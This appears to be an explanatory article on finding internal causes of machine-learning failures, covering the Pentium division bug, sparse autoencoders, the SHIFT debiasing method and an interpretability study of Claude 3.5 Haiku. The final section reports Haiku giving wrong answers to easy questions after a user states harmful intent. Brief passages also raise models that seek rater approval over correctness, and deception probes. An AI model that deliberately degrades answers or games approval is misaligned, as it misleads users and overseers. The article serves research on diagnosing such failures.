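# Finding the internal cause of machine learning failures before fixing them

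## Root causes in engineering and inside a neural network

When a machine learning model fails, its developers usually train it further on examples of the behaviour they want until the failure stops appearing. They can do this without learning what caused the failure. Some researchers take a slower approach: they look inside the trained model for the part of its computation that caused the failure, and choose a repair based on what they find.

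Engineers have long aimed to find the causes of failures in rockets, power plants and computer chips before fixing them. Root-cause analysis traces a failure back to the conditions whose removal would have prevented it and would keep it from happening again. Real investigations may not always get that far, but it is fairly clear what they would have to show. Most of those requirements also apply to machine learning, with some adjustment because nobody designed the parts of a trained neural network.

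### Symptoms and causes

In the early 2000s, NASA's procedures and training courses contained several conflicting definitions of "root cause". NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) tried to give the agency's engineers a shared definition. An investigation starts from a symptom, which NASA calls the undesired outcome, such as a failed valve, a schedule delay or a broken arm. The proximate cause is the event or condition that came immediately before the symptom and led directly to it. Root causes are the furthest back in the chain of causes, and intermediate causes lie between them and the proximate cause.

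NASA's example is a blown fuse. The lights go out because the fuse blew, so an electrician can replace it. The fuse blew because of a short circuit, so the electrician can also repair the wire. But the wire shorted because nobody maintained the wiring, and nobody maintained it because the maintenance budget was too small. If the electrician only repairs the wire, other systems neglected for the same reason may fail in the same way.

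The investigator includes a suspected condition in the chain as a cause if correcting it would have prevented the symptom. The investigator drops any other condition or keeps it only as a contributing factor, which NASA defines as something that may have helped bring about the failure but whose removal would not by itself have prevented it. If the accident destroyed the evidence, the investigator may call a cause "probable".

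In a 2017 edition of its mishap rules, which it has since replaced, NASA reserves "root cause" for organisational factors such as budgets, training and management decisions (NASA, 2017). The 2003 overview also allowed events and physical conditions. This broader definition is more useful for a fault inside a machine, because an investigator may trace a defect to a wrong formula or a bad data set without finding an organisational cause.

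### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. A year later, Thomas Nicely, a number theorist at Lynchburg College in Virginia, got inconsistent results while computing with twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). He narrowed the problem down to one division, 1/824633702441, which three Pentium computers got wrong and his older machines got right. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), the hardware researcher Ken Shirriff recounts this story and describes what he found when he examined the chip under a microscope.

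A larger error was discovered soon afterwards. The correct value of 4195835/3145727 is 1.33382044, but a Pentium gave 1.33373906, which is wrong from the fifth significant digit on. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3145727 gives a product 256 less than 4195835.

That was the symptom. To see the proximate cause one has to know how the chip divides. The method resembles long division on paper, except that the Pentium works in base 4 and allows negative digits. At each step the chip picks a digit *q* from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracts *q* times the divisor *d* from the current remainder *p*, and multiplies the result by four to get the next remainder:

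$$p_{\text{next}} = 4\,(p - q\,d)$$

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows that this works as long as the remainder's magnitude never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor. Within that limit, at least one of the five digits will keep the next remainder within it too, but once a remainder exceeds it, later digits cannot make up the difference.

The chip looks up each digit in a table of 2,048 cells rather than calculating it. The leading bits of the remainder determine the row, and the leading bits of the divisor determine the column. Five cells near the top edge of the table should have contained 2 but contained 0.

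The division 4195835/3145727 hits one of them. The chip first scales the divisor to lie between 1 and 2, which makes it 1.4999995, so the limit on the remainder is almost exactly 4. At the ninth digit the remainder is just under 4. The correct digit, 2, would make the next remainder about 4 × (4 − 3) = 4, still at the limit, but the chip uses 0, which makes it about 4 × 4 = 16. The circuit that reads the remainder covers only −8 to 8, so 16 wraps round to 0, and the division continues as if there were nothing left to divide. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works through all five columns in this way and finds that the chip loses a remainder of 3 in one of them and 4 in the others.

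The cells were wrong because one boundary in Intel's table was too low. To save time, the Pentium keeps the remainder as two numbers that it has not yet added together, and it adds only their leading bits to choose a row of the table. Dropping the other bits can put the lookup one row too low, a difference of 1/8. Designers of such dividers knew about this and allowed for it by lowering some of the boundaries between regions of the table by 1/8. The top boundary, between the cells that contain 2 and the cells that the chip should never need, should have stayed where it was. In Intel's table it was lower, which left 16 cells on the wrong side, 11 of which the chip never reads.

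Shirriff thinks the misplaced boundary caused the bug, as Pratt had suspected. Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), instead attributes it to a script that left out a few entries when copying the table into the chip's design. Shirriff does not believe this, because the missing entries follow the line expected from a mathematical mistake, and there is no reason a copying error would produce that pattern. He suspects that the "script" was the program that generated the table, with the wrong bound in it. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk a table inherited from the older 486 chip and justified the change with a faulty proof, but the 486 used a different division method and had no such table. Thirty years later, with the chip available for inspection, everyone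 agrees on which cells were wrong, but how they came to be wrong is still inferred.

The bug also got past Intel's tests before the chip went on sale. According to Pratt, a thorough test tries to exercise every part of a design that data can reach. If the engineers believe that certain cells are unreachable, nobody writes a test for them, and a mistake in that belief stays hidden. He adds that a proof checked by hand makes this worse because it reassures people who might otherwise have had a computer check it. The cells were also hard to hit by accident. Edelman proves that a division can reach a faulty cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones at particular binary places. With random numbers, about one division in nine billion goes wrong.

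That figure may be a poor measure of how much the bug mattered. Pratt estimated that a Pentium continuously dividing random numbers would make an error about every 75 minutes. If the inputs are small whole numbers, each reduced by one millionth, one division in 400 has a relative error of at least one millionth. Intel estimated that a typical user would see one error in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated one every few days. The two estimates differed only in the inputs they assumed.

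### A workaround and a corrected chip

Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, worked out what was wrong from a list of failed divisions. He built a simulation of the Pentium's divider with faulty table entries, adjusted it until it reproduced the known errors, and used it to predict new ones, including one in 4195835/3145727. According to Moler's *A Tale of Two Numbers*, Coe did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and checked that division on a demonstration machine. A suspected cause is much better supported if it correctly predicts new failures than if it only fits the known ones.

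Coe's model also led to a software repair. *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround*, by Coe, Mathisen and Moler, describes a check that a program can run before each division. If the divisor lies within certain bands, the program first multiplies both numbers by a constant that moves the divisor out of the band and leaves the quotient unchanged. Otherwise, it divides as usual. Multiplying by 15/16, for example, would change the divisor 1.4999995 to about 1.406, which falls in a column of the table with no faulty cell.

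A program with the workaround never gets a wrong quotient, but the table is still faulty, and any program without the check still fails. The workaround targets the symptom accurately because its designers knew the cause, but every program needs it for as long as the chip is in use.

Intel also corrected the chip by putting 2 in the five faulty cells and in every unused cell beyond the table's top boundary. This left no empty cell there for a division to hit. It also removed the jagged edge between the 2s and the unused cells, which had taken many terms to describe. Shirriff compared the two versions of the chip and found that the correction had removed about a third of the terms that define the table, although newspapers had reported at the time that Intel added circuitry for the missing entries. Owners of older chips needed a replacement because nobody could alter a Pentium after manufacture,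 and the exchange cost Intel $475 million.

### Six tests

The Pentium investigation did several separate things that together make its diagnosis convincing, and each can serve as a test of any other diagnosis.

1. Reproduction: investigators can make the failure happen again.
2. Location: they can point to a specific suspected cause.
3. Isolated change: altering that cause, and nothing else, removes the failure.
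4. Preservation: the system's other functions survive the change.
5. Origin: investigators trace the cause back to whatever put it there.
6. No return: the failure stays away in new situations and in later versions.

The diagnosis of the Pentium's division bug is well supported. The same two numbers gave the same wrong quotient every time, and Coe and others could identify the five lookup-table cells responsible. Intel's correction changed many more cells, but a working divider never reads the others, so the correction affected answers only through those five and could not disturb divisions that were already right. No inputs can lead the divider to an empty cell at that edge of the new table. Only the origin of the error is in some doubt, because Intel never confirmed the explanation that best fits the evidence, the misplaced boundary.

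A diagnosis can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The software workaround removes the failure for the programs that use it without changing the cause. Retraining a model until it stops misbehaving gives even weaker support for a diagnosis, because it can remove the failure before anyone has proposed a cause. If researchers did not try a test, the diagnosis has not passed it, even if it very likely would have.

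### The objection that there is no single root cause

Two well-known writers on safety think the search for a root cause is misguided. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in hospitals and elsewhere, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems have so many layers of defence that a disaster requires several faults together, each necessary but not enough alone. He thought that singling out one as the root cause was simply wrong and reflected a wish for something definite to blame. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers specified, because the components interact in a way that nobody planned for. An investigator who follows the chain of events backwards will then find no broken part, and will stop at whatever point seems natural or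 convenient.

The Pentium gives them some support, although it is a much simpler system than a hospital. Intel put a boundary in the wrong place. It also filled the unused cells with 0. If it had filled them with 2, as it did later, the mistake would have done no harm. A test aimed at the edge of the table would have caught the error before the chip went on sale. The misplaced boundary, the zeros and the missing test all pass NASA's check for a cause. A mathematician would probably call the boundary the root cause, and a chip-testing manager might well name the missing test. NASA's rules for when to stop are also partly practical. Investigators should keep asking why until they reach organisational factors, run out of data, or arrive at a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The agency also says that a failure typically has several root causes.

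The six tests still hold if we interpret them modestly. Passing them shows that a particular condition made a difference to a particular failure, but cannot show that the condition was the only cause or the deepest one.

Isolated change also becomes harder to interpret when a failure has several causes. If the failure needs all of them, as Cook describes, removing any one stops it, and an investigator who finds one may wrongly conclude that the others are harmless. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, removing only one changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly rule it out. Removing suspects in combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of suspects. In Leveson's case, where the failure is spread over many parts that all work as intended, there may be no suitable suspect to remove, and a diagnosis will then fail the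 location test for reasons that have little to do with the investigator's skill.

### What is different about a neural network

Somebody at Intel decided what each cell of the table should contain, so it was clear what it meant for a cell to be wrong. A neural network has no such specification. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, number in the billions in a large language model. Developers choose the arrangement of the operations, the training data, and a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the one they wanted. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

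Shirriff had to strip the metal off a chip and read its transistors one at a time. Investigating a neural network is easier in one way, because anyone who has the weights can read every number in the model, run it again on the same input, and change any part of it in seconds. But the numbers have no labels explaining what they do.

Most attempts to label them start from activations. A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The list may contain thousands of numbers. A single position in it, often called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers in the list. A direction that appears to stand for one concept is called a feature, or a latent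 in some papers. The strength of a feature in an activation is the distance that the activation extends along the feature's direction, expressed as a single number.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a second network, and its training task is to rewrite each activation *a* of the first network as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

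$$a \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and each *f* is the amount of that feature present. Training penalises the SAE for any difference between the sum and the real activation. It also keeps the number of features in use at one time low, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and name it. The dictionaries are very large. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a 2025 paper by Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI, typically uses one with two million features.

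The entries in the dictionary may not be the units in which the model works. Barez and colleagues list several known failure modes of SAEs, including features that never become active, features that duplicate one another, and dictionaries that change with the random seed used in training. A person, or sometimes another language model, names each feature by guessing from the examples what it represents.

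If investigators already know what information they are looking for, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it in a model's activations. For example, a probe trained on activations from many sentences, half of them in the past tense, learns to tell whether a new sentence is in the past tense. Probes take little compute to train, and researchers have used them widely since about 2016. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, someone could have read the sign of the remainder off the Pentium's circuit at every step without getting any closer to finding the bug.

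### Changing a feature to see what happens

SAEs and probes identify possible causes. To find out whether one is real, researchers have to change it, which they mostly do with two interventions.

Ablation sets a feature or component to zero, or to its average value, to see what changes. The average is often the fairer choice, because a value of exactly zero may never occur in normal use and could cause damage just by being unusual. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. If ablating a feature stops a failure, the failure depended on that feature, at least for the inputs tested. If steering a healthy model with the feature causes the failure, the feature is enough to produce it, although strong steering can produce effects that the model's own activity never would.

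Setting a whole layer to zero would stop most failures, but it would also stop everything else the model does, so an investigator usually wants a smaller change. The preservation test therefore matters more here than it did for the Pentium, where the corrected cells had no other function. A feature in a language model may well serve several purposes, and measurement is the only way to learn what else depends on it.

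Ablation is also slow when the suspects run into the millions, since each needs its own run of the model. Attribution is the usual shortcut: an estimate, from one gradient calculation, of what ablating each feature would do. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature is the rate at which the loss changes as the feature's value goes up slightly, and a single backward pass through the model yields enough information to calculate it for every feature in a layer. The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same all the way from the feature's actual value to its average value:

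$$\text{change in loss} \approx \text{gradient} \times (\text{average value} - \text{actual value})$$

If a feature has a gradient of −0.2, a value of 3.0 on the text in question, and an average value of 0.5 over ordinary text, setting it to its average should change the loss by −0.2 × (0.5 − 3.0) = 0.5. A language model's loss on an answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives that answer, so a rise of 0.5 multiplies the probability by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. A probability of 80% should therefore fall to about 49%, which means the feature was helping to produce the answer.

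Both factors matter. A feature with the same gradient of −0.2 whose actual value is also 0.5 has an attribution of zero. Turning it up would make the answer more likely, but it played no special part in producing this one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise distinguish features that *could* cause an output, which the gradient alone identifies, from features that did, which attribution identifies. To focus on the bad behaviour, they have the model answer the same prompt twice, once with the behaviour and once without, and subtract one set of attributions from the other. Averaging over many such pairs removes much of the noise from particular words.

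The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two values. Suppose a feature with value *x* gives an answer the probability 1/(1 + e^−(4x−4)), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 100%. At *x* = 3.0 the probability is 99.97%, and the gradient of the loss is only about −0.0013. The formula therefore predicts that moving the feature to its average of 0.5 will raise the loss by 0.003. In fact the probability drops to 12% and the loss rises by 2.1, more than 600 times the estimate. An investigator who trusted the estimate would have ruled out the real cause because the probability was so close to 100%, where the curve is nearly flat. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two values helps but takes more calculation. Even a perfect estimate would only describe removing one feature at a time, so it could miss a feature when a second one can do the same job. Attribution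 is best for making a shortlist of features, which researchers then check by actually ablating or steering them.

### Internal causes and training causes

Suppose a company trains a model to sort job applications, using its recruiters' past decisions as the correct answers, and the model marks down anyone with a gap in their employment. Researchers find a feature that is active on such gaps, ablate it, and the bias disappears. They have found the internal cause, which is the part of a trained model's computation that can be changed to remove the failure. They have not yet explained why the model has that feature or why it counts against the applicant. The training cause is the data, reward or training step that put the internal cause into the model. In this example, it would be the recruiters' habit of rejecting people with gaps.

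In the Pentium, the five wrong cells correspond to the internal cause and the misplaced boundary to the training cause. The two causes need different repairs. Ablating the feature fixes the current model, but if the company trains next year's model on the same decisions, the bias will probably come back, perhaps in a feature that looks different. Correcting the decisions protects next year's model but doesn't fix the one already in use.

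Testing an internal cause is also cheaper than testing a training cause, because it takes only a few runs of the model. The direct way to show that a particular set of examples was the training cause is to retrain the model without them and see whether the fault still appears, which can cost a great deal of money for a large model. Identifying the training cause is enough for the origin test, but an investigator following NASA's rules would also ask why nobody at the company had looked at the recruiters' decisions before training a model to copy them.

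## A profession classifier that relied on gender

The recruiting model that marked down gaps in employment was invented, but researchers have done much the same investigation on a real classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. It learned to rely mostly on gender. They then found and removed the features responsible, after which the classifier relied mostly on profession, although they never trained it on a female professor or a male nurse.

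Marks, Rager and colleagues call the method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. A spurious feature, such as gender here, predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The first version of the paper covered only Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. The published version (2025) also covers Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has more than two billion.

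### Building in the fault

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labeled with profession and gender. The researchers drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set, which they used for training, contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set, which they kept for measuring the results, has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

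To build the classifier, they ran each biography through the language model, averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They did not change the language model's weights.

On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier gave the right profession 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female.

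Those two figures are enough to work out how the classifier treated different people. Let *s* be its accuracy on the people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and *c* its accuracy on those who don't. Each group makes up half of the balanced set. A correct answer about someone who fits the pattern also matches their gender, while a correct answer about someone who doesn't fit goes against it, so

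$$\text{profession accuracy} = \frac{s + c}{2}, \qquad \text{gender accuracy} = \frac{s + (1 - c)}{2}$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives *s* = 99.3% and *c* = 24.5%. The classifier was almost perfect on people like those in its training data, but it misclassified about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses.

### From half a million features to 55

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia's activations at many points in the model. The SAEs at the 16 points before the layer that the classifier reads have roughly half a million features in total, so they next shortlisted features by attribution.

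They calculated the attributions from the classifier's loss on the ambiguous set. Because a single gradient underestimated the effects in some of the earliest layers, they averaged gradients at ten points between each feature's actual value and zero. In Pythia, 67 features had an estimated effect above the threshold of 0.1, which is enough to lower a probability from 90% to about 81%. In Gemma, 46 features were above a separate threshold.

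Attribution cannot separate relevant features from irrelevant ones here because, on the ambiguous set, a feature that detects the word "she" helps the classifier just as a feature that detects hospital wards does. So the researchers inspected each shortlisted feature by hand, looking at the passages of general text where it was strongest and the words it made the language model more likely to predict. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to the task. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They marked 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features as irrelevant.

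They then ablated the marked features. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set with the ablations in place.

### What the ablations did

The accuracies below are percentages on the balanced set. A gender accuracy near 50 is best because it means the answers carry no information about gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

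| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
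| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the particular features chosen, not from disturbing the model in general. The researchers also tried using neurons instead of features, but could not tell what individual neurons represented. Even when they used the balanced set to pick the neurons most involved in gender, ablating those neurons worked less well than SHIFT because they also carried information about profession.

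In Pythia, the ablations seem to have removed only the accuracy that came from the gender shortcut. By the same calculation as before, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3% to 92.5%, close to the 92.4% for the classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, the ablations also damaged the classifier's ability to tell the professions apart. Accuracy on those two groups fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, well below the 95.6% for the classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining repaired the damage without bringing the bias back.

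On Pythia, this diagnosis passes five of the six tests, although the researchers already knew the origin because they had chosen the biased training set themselves. It does not pass the test of no return, because they tried the repaired classifier only on the same two professions from the same collection.

### Why it needs no balanced examples

The main claim for SHIFT is that it works without any labelled examples for which gender and profession would give different answers. On the ambiguous set, a classifier that uses gender and one that uses profession give identical answers, so they are equally accurate, and more training on the same data would not help.

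Most other remedies avoid this problem by finding exceptions to the pattern. Developers can collect biographies of female professors, or give extra weight to the few they have. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies invariant risk minimisation to the same biographies. This method uses two training sets in which gender predicts profession to different degrees, and looks for a single classifier that is the best possible for both. It also needs people who break the pattern in at least one of the sets.

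In SHIFT, a person who knows the task supplies the missing information. That person can see that "née" has no bearing on whether someone is a nurse, even if every example in the data suggests that it does. Once the gender features are gone, retraining on the ambiguous set is fairly safe because the activations contain little information about gender, so the classifier has to use the information that remains.

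This would be valuable where exceptions are hard to get. Marks and colleagues mention data sets in which each class's examples come from a different source, so signs of the source predict the class. They also mention a worry about advanced language models trained on human ratings. If raters approve of any answer that looks right to them, no one can tell from the ratings whether a model aims to be right or aims for approval.

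The keyword method, which the paper calls concept bottleneck probing, also needs no balanced examples. A person writes down 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier receives only how similar each biography is to each word. On Gemma, this method beat SHIFT without retraining by 14 percentage points and trailed SHIFT with retraining by about 5. It takes much less work than training SAEs and reading features, but the person must be able to list in advance what *should* matter.

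### How much depended on the people

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT can work even if nobody knows beforehand what the unintended signal is. Their experiment does not really test this, because they had built the gender shortcut into the data and knew it was there when they read the features. Someone without that knowledge might well have noticed that many of the important features were active on pronouns and women's names. To find out, they would need to give the shortlist to people who had not been told about the shortcut.

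They also used the balanced set once before the final measurements, to choose a layer of Gemma. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so they picked the one whose classifier did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement. This choice made the fault larger but did not help them decide which features to remove.

They judged the features well, at least on Pythia. Ablating the 55 features they chose gave the same overall accuracy as ablating 55 chosen with the help of the balanced set, and higher accuracy for the worst group. The features were also unusually easy to interpret. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of features from 0 to 100, and the most important ones for this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for the most important neurons. The paper acknowledges that different people may still label the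 same feature differently.

An SAE's sum of features never matches the activation exactly. Marks and colleagues found that in Pythia the leftover part accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations. This part has no label to judge, so SHIFT leaves it in place, along with any gender information it contains. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for rarer concepts. These captured some of what the general SAEs had missed and raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%.

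Reading features is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to do it. They labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions where the model's labels differed from theirs. They then measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. On a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, 0.44 would mean agreeing 72% of the time. This agreement is modest, and the model tended to miss features that were related to the concept.

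### The task becomes a benchmark

The same researchers also tried replacing the judge with a probe trained to detect gender. They ranked the features by their attribution to the probe and ablated the top ones. The results were similar to those with the judge (a correlation of 0.81), and the procedure took seconds.

This became the spurious correlation removal test in a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, applied to more than 200 SAEs. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

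$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma, before retraining.

The benchmark keeps SHIFT's ablation but drops the part that made the method interesting. It requires someone to know already that gender is the problem and to have examples in which gender varies separately from profession, which are used to train the gender probe. With those examples and their profession labels, a developer could simply train a fair classifier. This is not a flaw in a benchmark meant to compare SAEs, but a high score doesn't show whether a person could have found the shortcut unaided.

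Spurious correlation removal scores may not reveal much about SAEs either. David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He created artificial activations from known features so he could build a perfect dictionary and compare it with 35 trained SAEs. The perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of them on spurious correlation removal. When the test ablated 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse. On a real language model, two of four SAEs scored lower as training went on, even when the test ablated only ten features. Chanin recommends against using the test, but *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) relied on it three months later.

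The audit weakens the case that Marks and colleagues found the units in which the model represents gender. If ablating parts of an imperfect dictionary can remove more bias than ablating the true features, then removing the bias is only weak evidence for that claim. The audit does not cast doubt on the accuracies they measured.

### Larger models

Results from SAEBench, which includes models of up to nine billion parameters, suggest that finding all the relevant features gets harder as dictionaries grow. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries did worse on spurious correlation removal for most types of SAE. They suspect that a concept covered by one feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrower features in a large one, so ablating the same number of features removes less of the concept. Only the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally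 improved with size. A person using SHIFT on a large dictionary would presumably have to read more features for each concept and could more easily miss one.

The fault also appears less reliably in a larger model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on male professors and female nurses, the one built on Pythia-70M relied slightly more on gender, with 77% accuracy on gender and 72% on profession. The one built on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, with 64% accuracy on gender and 86% on profession. To have a substantial signal to remove, they reversed the test for Gemma and ablated profession to improve the classification of gender. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes a similar difficulty. The words people use about their work predict their profession so well that the experimenters had to make a quarter of the training labels wrong to make gender a competitive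 predictor.

The repair does work on other models that have the fault. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran the task on three language models, selecting the SAE features with a sparse linear classifier instead of attribution. Its results matched SHIFT's or were slightly better, with gender accuracy close to 50%.

### Deleting the words instead

A LessWrong forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, makes the more damaging criticism that the task is too easy. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia, ten are in the embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token before any layer processes it, so they can only reflect which token is present. Ablating just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for ablating all 55.

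Removing the embedding feature for "she" is nearly the same as deleting the word "she", so the post also reports a test of deleting words directly. With pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted from the biographies, an ordinary classifier trained on the biased set reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% for the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. Deleting the words did not require an SAE or a person to read its features.

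The comparison slightly favors word deletion, which did this well only when the classifier read an early layer of Pythia. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%. Word deletion also requires knowing that gender is the shortcut, but in practice the original experiment required this too.

The ablations outside the embedding helped somewhat on their own, giving 84% accuracy but only 58.5% for the worst group. A commenter who accepted the criticism took this, together with the results on Gemma, as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work on harder problems. The commenter worried that SHIFT might have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter still saw an advantage in SHIFT, because reading the features can reveal a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

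A harder test would need a shortcut that no list of words can capture. The commenter suggested a set of Amazon reviews that Karvonen and colleagues had used, where the two concepts to separate are the type of product and whether the reviewer liked it. The post proposes going further by using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to remove a preference for flattery from the models that score answers during training.

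## Three attempts to explain and correct wrong answers

Marks and colleagues knew what was wrong with their classifier because they had built the fault into it. A developer usually starts with less, perhaps only a list of questions that a model gets wrong. In 2025 and 2026, three groups started from such errors and looked for a cause inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic traced most of the errors they studied to one feature. Two researchers auditing the older model GPT-2 found a feature that was active on most of its errors, but the errors continued after they ablated it. A medical team could read the right answer from a model's activations but in most cases could not get the model to give it.

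### Wrong answers after a harmful request

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answers easy multiple-choice questions reliably, but it often picks a wrong option if the user first mentions a plan to use the answer to do harm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) investigates this behaviour, which the company calls harm pressure. The team asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

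The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each and paired every question with a statement of harmful intent. Without the statements, Haiku answered all 129 correctly. With them, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%). A score near 50% looks more like a disruption of whatever normally selects the right option than a systematic choice of the wrong one, which would have produced a score close to zero.

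Attention heads do much of that selecting. They are the parts of each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a score, and copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. The score depends on the activation at the current token, called the query, and the activation at the earlier token, called the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rewrote both activations as sums of features. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, apart from a constant and some leftover terms:

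$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i \, g_j \, w_{ij}$$

Here *f* is the amount of a feature in the query, *g* is the amount of a feature in the key, and *w* depends on the head's weights and the directions of the two features. A positive *w* increases the head's attention to the earlier token, and a negative *w* decreases it.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A feature they named "correct answer" was active on 1945. At the end of the prompt, where Haiku has to give a letter, another feature signaled that a multiple-choice answer was due. In a few heads this pair of features has a positive *w*, so those heads copy mainly from the correct option, including its letter. The researchers confirmed this by steering the "correct answer" feature down on the right option and up on wrong ones.

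The harmful statement usually didn't change which option Haiku's activations marked as correct. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases. But under harm pressure, the heads gave the two options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one, so the errors did not come from a later layer swapping a correctly copied letter for the other one.

The remaining explanation was interference with the attention scores. One feature stood out, which the researchers named "refuse and redirect" because in ordinary text it is active where the model responds to a harmful request by offering a safer alternative. Steering this feature down restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 questions. Changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

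The refusal feature interacts with features that are active on harmful phrases. The interaction is strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The researchers had expected the refusal feature to work against the "correct answer" feature, but those two barely interact. As an invented example, suppose a head normally gives the right option a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so the right option gets about seven times as much attention. If the harm features are more active on the right option, the refusal feature might subtract 3 from its score and only 1 from the other. Both scores are then zero, and the head copies equally from the two options.

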